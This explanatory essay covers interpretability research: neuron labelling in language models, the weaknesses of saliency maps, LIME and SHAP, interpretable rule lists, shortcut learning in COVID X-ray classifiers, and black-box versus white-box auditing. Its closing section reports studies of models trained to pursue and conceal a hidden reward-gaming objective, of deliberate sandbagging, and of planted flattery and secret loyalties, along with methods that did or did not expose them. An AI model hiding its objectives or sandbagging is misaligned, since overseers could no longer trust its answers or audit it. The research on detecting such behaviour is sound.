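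### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to interpret the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Only about 1.7% counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds just one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more modern model, roughly 90% have one main meaning, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

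These percentages measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a short explanation of each neuron, another step used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations word by word, and the neuron counted only if the predictions were close to the real values. The new audits test whether a neuron has one main job. The "iy" neuron could easily pass the audits' test and fail the 2023 one, because "words containing iy" does not help predict a response to "do it yourself".

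The unit of counting also changed: the Qwen figure is for neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In recent models, activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the audit evaluates each sign separately. A neuron with one function on the positive side and an unrelated function on the negative side would count as two clean poles. This matters less for GPT-2 XL, because its neurons' activations barely go below zero.

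The 1.7% and 70% figures at least come from the same model, and the sample of 500 is large enough that chance would move the 70% figure by only about four points either way. The uncertainty comes from judging what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says the result depends on where one sets the threshold, especially on how many weak activations one includes. One neuron, for example, activates strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations in the samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were something other than an arbitrary mixture. The audits are good evidence that the old figure badly understated how many neurons make sense, but they do not show a 40-fold or 50-fold improvement.

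Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that labels could ever guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

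Cammarata revised the essay on October 30. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This is a real concession to Nanda's side. Someone who knew only the label "V shape" would have a good idea why cats and cars share a neuron, but might predict poorly how it responds to a plain letter V.

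### What the later experiments found

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), a technical companion, appeared on November 10. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its blocks of neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small rise in loss can undo a good deal of training. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

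They also tested whether written descriptions predict a neuron's activity, which is closer to the standard of 2023. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder. In a more demanding experiment, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

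All the sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed was about 20 times as high, which leaves a reader with more to follow.

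*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already shown, independently of Goodfire, that researchers can describe a computation using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts about 1% of the time or less. This is the best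 support so far for Cammarata's view, and it suggests that much of the disagreement over polysemantic neurons came from looking only at what makes them fire.

### Labels and behaviour

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. This can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing each neuron's job doesn't show how the neurons act together to produce the model's behaviour. In the companion paper's sparsest setting, 320 neurons remained active in each layer for each word, which makes 51,040 pairs in a single layer, not counting larger groups or connections between layers.

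Researchers have begun to identify which neurons models use for some narrow tasks. Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handle the step from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such groups that did not specify their function in advance. In one case, a prediction stayed nearly the same when six neurons and four "always on" ones were kept and all the others in the same blocks of six layers were switched off. Many other prompts remained unexplained, perhaps because the computation behind them involves too many neurons.

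Labels on single neurons may not suit some concepts. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as lying on loops, like the numbers in the network that learned clock arithmetic. A neuron that responds most to Tuesday might therefore be tracking a position on the loop, and labeling it "Tuesday" would explain little about how the model works out what day comes three days later.

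Neuron labels already have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons chosen by their apparent meaning could detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, which doesn't require anyone to know what any neuron means.

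## Explanations computed after the decision, and how they mislead

Most people who want to know why a model made a decision use a post-hoc explanation instead of studying the model's neurons. A separate method computes this explanation after the model has decided. The usual kind, called feature attribution, gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. A "feature" is an input, such as a person's income or a pixel in a photograph. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Unfaithful explanations can look just as convincing, so readers often can't tell the difference.

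### Three ways to score the inputs

A saliency map shows which parts of a picture mattered to an image classifier. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but this gradient measures how the score for a class, such as "bird", changes with each pixel. Pixels with larger gradients appear brighter on the map.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. The hidden unit in the loan network outputs zero for an applicant with two missed payments, and its gradient for missed payments is also zero, although clearing one of them would raise the output to 0.168. Integrated Gradients, a popular variant, reduces this problem by starting from a baseline, such as a black picture, and moving in small steps to the real picture. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Other variants average the maps of several noisy copies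 of the picture (SmoothGrad), discard negative gradients during the backward pass (guided backpropagation) or use gradients at a late layer to draw a coarser map (GradCAM).

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. To explain one refused loan, it makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula is a local surrogate, meaning that it only has to match the model near this applicant. If f is the model and g is the formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises:

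Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies, x′. The function π makes copies that resemble the real applicant count for more, and Ω penalises formulas that use many inputs. The weights in the chosen formula are the explanation.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the average output when the model has only the inputs in the set S, with values from other people filled in for the rest. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

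φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which the members of S come before i and the other inputs come after. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds across all orderings. The values for all the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output.

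Suppose an applicant has two problems, a missed payment and a high debt share. Model A gives 10 penalty points only if both are present, and model B gives 10 if at least one is present. To keep the sums simple, a missing input counts as "no problem".

| | Model A (both needed) | Model B (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the missed payment only | 0 | 10 |
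| Output with high debt only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of the missed payment | ½(0 − 0) + ½(10 − 0) = 5 | ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5 |
| Shapley value of high debt | 5 | 5 |

The two explanations are identical, but the applicant needs different advice for each model. She can remove the penalty by fixing either problem under model A, but has to fix both under model B. A linear formula fitted to the four cases, weighted equally, also gives each problem a 5 for both models, and only its constant differs between them. One number per input can't show how the inputs combine, and those combinations made the 500 decision trees and the loan network hard to follow.

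### Testing the explanations

Researchers usually test these methods indirectly because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, nobody has the true scores to compare an explanation with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomized Inception v3, an object-recognition network, block by block from the output back to the input. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

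Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. A bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", lost all relation to the originals almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which carries the shapes in the image into the map. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some maps still highlighted the object in a way a person might accept as sensible. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

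These checks can rule a method out, but they can't show that it is faithful. A map may depend on the weights and still leave out what matters. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a husky photograph for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one explaining "transverse flute".

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They depend on the model's outputs for altered copies of an applicant, which often combine values that no real applicant has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide a racist model. From the records of 6,172 Florida defendants, they built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone, then added a detector that could tell real records from altered copies. The combined model used race for real defendants and a meaningless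 decoy input for the copies.

LIME ranked the decoy as the most important feature for every defendant in the test set. In one example the score for race went from −0.42 to 0, although the model still decided every real case by race. SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants with one decoy and 67% with two, and the disguised model made the same decision as the racist one in only 91% of real cases. Anyone building a deceptive model also needs to know which method the auditor will use, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Even a model that was not built to deceive can behave strangely on unrealistic inputs, because its training data included none, and its LIME and SHAP scores will then partly reflect that behaviour.

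People can guard against misleading explanations by using several methods and checking whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often run into disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. For images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a follow-up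 study, practitioners either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while Integrated Gradients divides up the difference from a baseline, so both can be right. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are adequate. SHAP and the linear formula agreed about models A and B, but neither could tell the two models apart.

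### What SHAP scores cannot tell an applicant

A refused applicant usually wants to know whether changing something would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at such questions. A method is complete if the scores it gives the inputs add up to the model's output minus the average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

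Suppose a model uses only income, and that it outputs 0.46 for our applicant and 0.40 on average over past applicants. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. If we then change the model only for people with very high incomes, so that the average rises to 0.60, the score becomes −0.14, although the model treats our applicant and everyone with a similar income as before. Neither score shows whether earning slightly more would help her.

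The theorem makes this general. Suppose that someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when the second and the first description are true, in the worst case over all the models that fit each description. For any rule based on the scores:

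specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit. The proof needs a type of model flexible enough to change its outputs for inputs far from the applicant's without changing them for inputs near hers, which neural networks can do. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with how the output changed when they altered each input slightly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images. They suggest instead running the model many times with the input changed, as the bank did when it removed the missed payment and reran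 the vote. They calculate that finding out whether a model responds to a watermark ten pixels in size could take about 20,000 runs, even assuming that its output never changes too abruptly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). If income and credit limit rise together, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on credit limit. A ranking that puts one above the other must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. Declaring the two inputs tied avoids this but gives up completeness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 sparse-autoencoder features inside a language model and compared the scores with the effects of turning those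 features up or down. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, but no significant correlation with its direction.

### More than one correct mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability should be less vulnerable to these problems, because researchers can test an explanation by changing the network itself. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. But several circuits may pass the same test.

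In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The test is lenient because a circuit passes if it can compute XOR alone, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out.

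The same thing happens in language models, but it may matter less there. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one task, copying a sequence, from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed according to how common the copied words were, and even between repeated searches with equally common words. Yet they apparently all reflected the same computation. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in every model but the smallest, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

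*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of a single task often worked poorly on one another's examples, which suggests that models sometimes use several mechanisms for what people consider one task. Researchers can't tell whether two circuits reflect the same mechanism by comparing their diagrams, so they have to try each circuit on the other's inputs.

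Groups of neurons raise similar questions. In Goodfire's essay on clean neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 particular neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons changed little. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group changed the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of these questions, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

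In a more worrying experiment, Yavuz set 12 of a model's neurons to zero, which reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The model needed the 12 neurons to be on, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Their activations were almost the same for every question, and replacing them with activations from questions about other countries barely changed the preference. With only the usual control, the comparison with random neurons, it would be natural to conclude that the 12 neurons stored facts about capitals.

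The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent within a task but much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its use. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may need only one that works, even if others would work equally well. An auditor who has to establish that a bank refused a loan for a lawful reason needs more, because two explanations that pass the same tests could give different reasons for the refusal.

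### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin recommends building models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores produced by COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

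Complexity also causes mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each fact independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record.

As an alternative, Rudin offers a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
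2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS finds the rule list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the training error rate by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared such lists with COMPAS on ten test sets.

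| | CORELS rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, prior offences, sex | More than 130 |
| Open to inspection | Yes | No |
| Average accuracy | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

The two are equally accurate, and both are wrong about one defendant in three. They also wrongly predict reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Anyone can read the list's rules and see that none mentions race, but that does not make the list fair.

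This famous comparison is weak evidence about complex models. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is opaque only because it is secret. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but not whether they would gain any from a neural network.

She has better evidence for that. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. She also argues more generally that among the many models that fit the data about equally well, at least one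 is probably readable. This abundance of good models also makes rankings of correlated inputs unstable.

The main objection is that interpretable models work best on tables of data, where each input means something by itself. A rule can use a person's income, but a rule about one pixel or one letter would be useless. Rudin largely agrees, and limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful inputs.

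Even for data in tables, the most accurate models may now be opaque. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe large pre-trained networks that perform best in the field but whose reasoning nobody can follow. They replaced the last step with a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases, and performance on 55 datasets stayed on par. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted towards a refusal, and by how much. But an opaque network still decides which borrowers are similar, so the model is readable only at its last step. Simpler models are readable throughout, but some take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets, found that training took significantly longer for those designed to be as short as possible.

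Image models can also be made partly interpretable. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and that are about as accurate as the networks they came from. These comparisons produce the classification, so they explain it more faithfully than a saliency map drawn afterwards. But the network learns what counts as a similar throat in a form a person can't read. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image model, whose built-in maps do change when its weights are randomised.

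Language has no equivalent so far. The small sparse transformer of the previous section comes closest, but it only makes individual neurons easier to label. Rudin has proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. A bank could do that for its loan model in anywhere from an afternoon to a month, depending on its data, and the result would show whether the black box was worth having. A chatbot maker couldn't do the same, because it would have no readable model to test.

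## Studying an opaque algorithm scientifically

No readable model can yet replace a chatbot, so researchers who want to understand chatbots have to study opaque models. A scientific account of any algorithm should offer a mechanism, predictions for untested conditions, controlled variation, and replicable results. Pomerleau's diagnosis of his driving network had the first three. He identified a mechanism (steering by the roadside grass), made a prediction that the guardrail pictures confirmed, and deliberately varied the roadside in his repair.

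Opacity hinders all four. Several explanations of one network can pass the same test, so researchers can rarely be sure that a proposed mechanism is the right one. Without a known mechanism, they can predict behavior only in cases that resemble ones already tested, and Nguyen notes that nobody has a generally reliable way to tell which inputs are too unlike the training data. The main exceptions are scaling laws, which relate a model's final loss to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. In their simplest form, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage, and the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude. A company can therefore forecast the loss of a model it has not built yet, but not which questions the model will get wrong.

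Controlled variation is quick, because anyone with access can change an input and rerun the model. But the experimenter has to guess what to change, and the model may rely on something no person would think of.

Deep learning has trouble with both kinds of replication that Nguyen distinguishes, even though people can copy code and data exactly. Results are reproducible if someone who implements the method again gets similar numbers, but different implementations of the same algorithm can perform quite differently. Conclusions are reproducible if they still hold when the set-up changes, but findings about which method is best often change when researchers test more settings.

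### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

Training tends to produce models that depend on cues like the roadside grass, which is called shortcut learning. Nguyen cites a well-known case in which image classifiers recognised cows much more often on grass than on a beach. The best-studied medical example dates from 2020, when several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately.

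X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce that year, so the developers took them from one collection and X-rays of people without COVID-19 from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the collections, medical or not, to tell which images were positive.

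The usual measure for such networks is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose hospitals A and B each X-ray 1,000 people, and 300 of those at A have pneumonia but only 10 of those at B. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks everyone from A above everyone from B has an AUC of 0.78. In the COVID-19 data, where all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another, ranking patients by source would give an AUC of 1.

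The test set could not reveal the problem because its images came from the same two collections as the training images. The developers had set the test images aside before training began, which is normally good practice. But in this extreme case of underspecification, a network that recognised the collection and one that recognised the disease would both have done well on the test.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested their networks on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set also did badly. The second result was more surprising because the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region and one research team. However, the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

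An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gives exact scores for the same effect. It used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University.

| Source of the training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 at Indiana |
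| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 at Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana |

When scored on each hospital's images separately, the network trained on both hospitals did about as well as the networks trained on one, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It seemed much better on the combined set, but knowing which hospital an image came from helps there and not within a single hospital. Ranking patients in the combined set by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, without any X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

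### How the researchers found the shortcut

A drop in performance at a new hospital can have several causes, so DeGrave and colleagues first checked some other explanations. Simpler networks had the same drop, so excess complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it could not be explained by any Spanish patients who had tested positive for the virus but had normal-looking lungs.

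They then made saliency maps, using a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two collections. Next, the researchers trained a different kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and positive X-rays to look like negative ones. It changed how cloudy the lungs were, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

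Saliency maps alone would have been weak evidence because they can mislead, as the previous section explained. The researchers used them to decide what to vary. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers between the positive and the negative image. This raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million and cut them for the positive image by a factor of about 280. As a control, they made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size in each image. Going by the reported p-values, only four of those swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the patient's shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, close to where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

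This is good evidence that the networks used the markers and the patient's position. It is less certain how much of their performance came from the disease itself. DeGrave and colleagues say only a minority did, since half was lost at the new hospitals and, they argue, shortcuts that work in more than one place explain some of the rest. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at a new hospital, and sex might be related to who has COVID-19. The researchers showed that such shortcuts were available, but did not measure how much each contributed. They are still right to warn that a model can pass a test at another hospital while using a shortcut there too.

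DeGrave and colleagues trained their own copies of the published designs. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published designs, DarkCovidNet, CoroNet and COVIDNet. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public test set, but could not tell the diagnoses apart on images from real hospital practice. The failure probably did little harm. DeGrave said in a 2021 news item from the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

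Better data can help. A network described in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. That is far less impressive than the early claims, and the network caught only about half of the COVID-19 cases at its fixed cut-off, but its AUC on its own source was a fair guide to its AUC elsewhere. Researchers can also examine a dataset before anyone trains on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. The method only covers shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

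The problem has continued since the pandemic. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several kinds of network on public chest X-rays and found that all of them did consistently worse on images from other institutions. They usually caught most of the sick patients but raised more false alarms. Differences between datasets affected performance more than the design of the network did.

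### Repeating an experiment on a closed model

Anyone can download the X-rays and code that DeGrave and colleagues used, but most outsiders studying the leading commercial language models can only send text and read the reply. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare this black-box access with white-box access, which includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

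A researcher who sees only a system's outputs can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but can't show that none exists from any finite number of replies without further assumptions. It is also hard to tell which part of a product is responsible for its behavior. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. If it answers an exam question correctly, an outsider can't check whether the question was in the training data.

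Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can collect any number of conversations in which it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. That would be stronger evidence than the conversations, though a single classifier might fail only because the auditor picked the wrong kind.

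Closed models also make experiments harder to replicate. A company can update a model without announcing it or changing its name. If someone repeats an experiment six months later and gets a different answer, outsiders can't easily tell whether the original result was wrong or the company changed the model, its filters or its hidden instructions. A dated version number helps until the company withdraws that version, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running the same version.

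*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that output-only testing should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides direct evidence of how a system behaves and can be used on any system, however it is built. This is compatible with the work of Casper and colleagues, who propose ways to give auditors more access without letting the weights leak, such as software that runs an auditor's analysis on the company's own computers, or a secure room on the company's premises. Either would improve audits. But replication normally means that any sceptical outsider can check a result, and a company is unlikely to give all of them access.

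### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested how much access matters, in an experiment it called an auditing game. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the company trained a version of its model Claude to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when people would want a different answer. The researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and taught Claude about them. They then trained it to conceal its objective when questioned.

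Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange text with the model and failed despite a lot of effort.

One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message. The researchers had trained it to conceal its objective only when it wrote as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when it wrote as the user. Sparse autoencoders also helped by identifying features that were active when the objective was influencing an answer, even an answer to an innocuous question.

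The result agrees with Casper and colleagues, but the experiment leaves several questions open. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which they needed. The data may have made the task artificially easy, because it included documents describing the biases. An objective that arose by accident would come with no such documents. Only one team worked without access, and the experiment used only one model, which did have a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that were not deliberately underperforming, and the investigators did poorly at telling them from those that were.

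Anthropic's model is not public, but *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar one made from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Making Anthropic's model write the user's message revealed something about its biases in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a text about the assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the copy. The copy had a different starting model and slightly different training, so the original figures may well be right, but the conclusion that these methods expose a hidden objective did not hold for the copy.

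A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that was active whenever the copy exploited one of the biases. But in the unaltered Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone who didn't already know the answer.

A larger experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if at least one was right.

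| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied prompts for simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's outputs, and sparse autoencoders helped very little. The test conditions account for some of the apparent contradiction. The agent did not have the training data, and some of the output-only tools need more control over the text than a chat window gives. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use good evidence from its tools. A skilled human team might get more out of the same tools.

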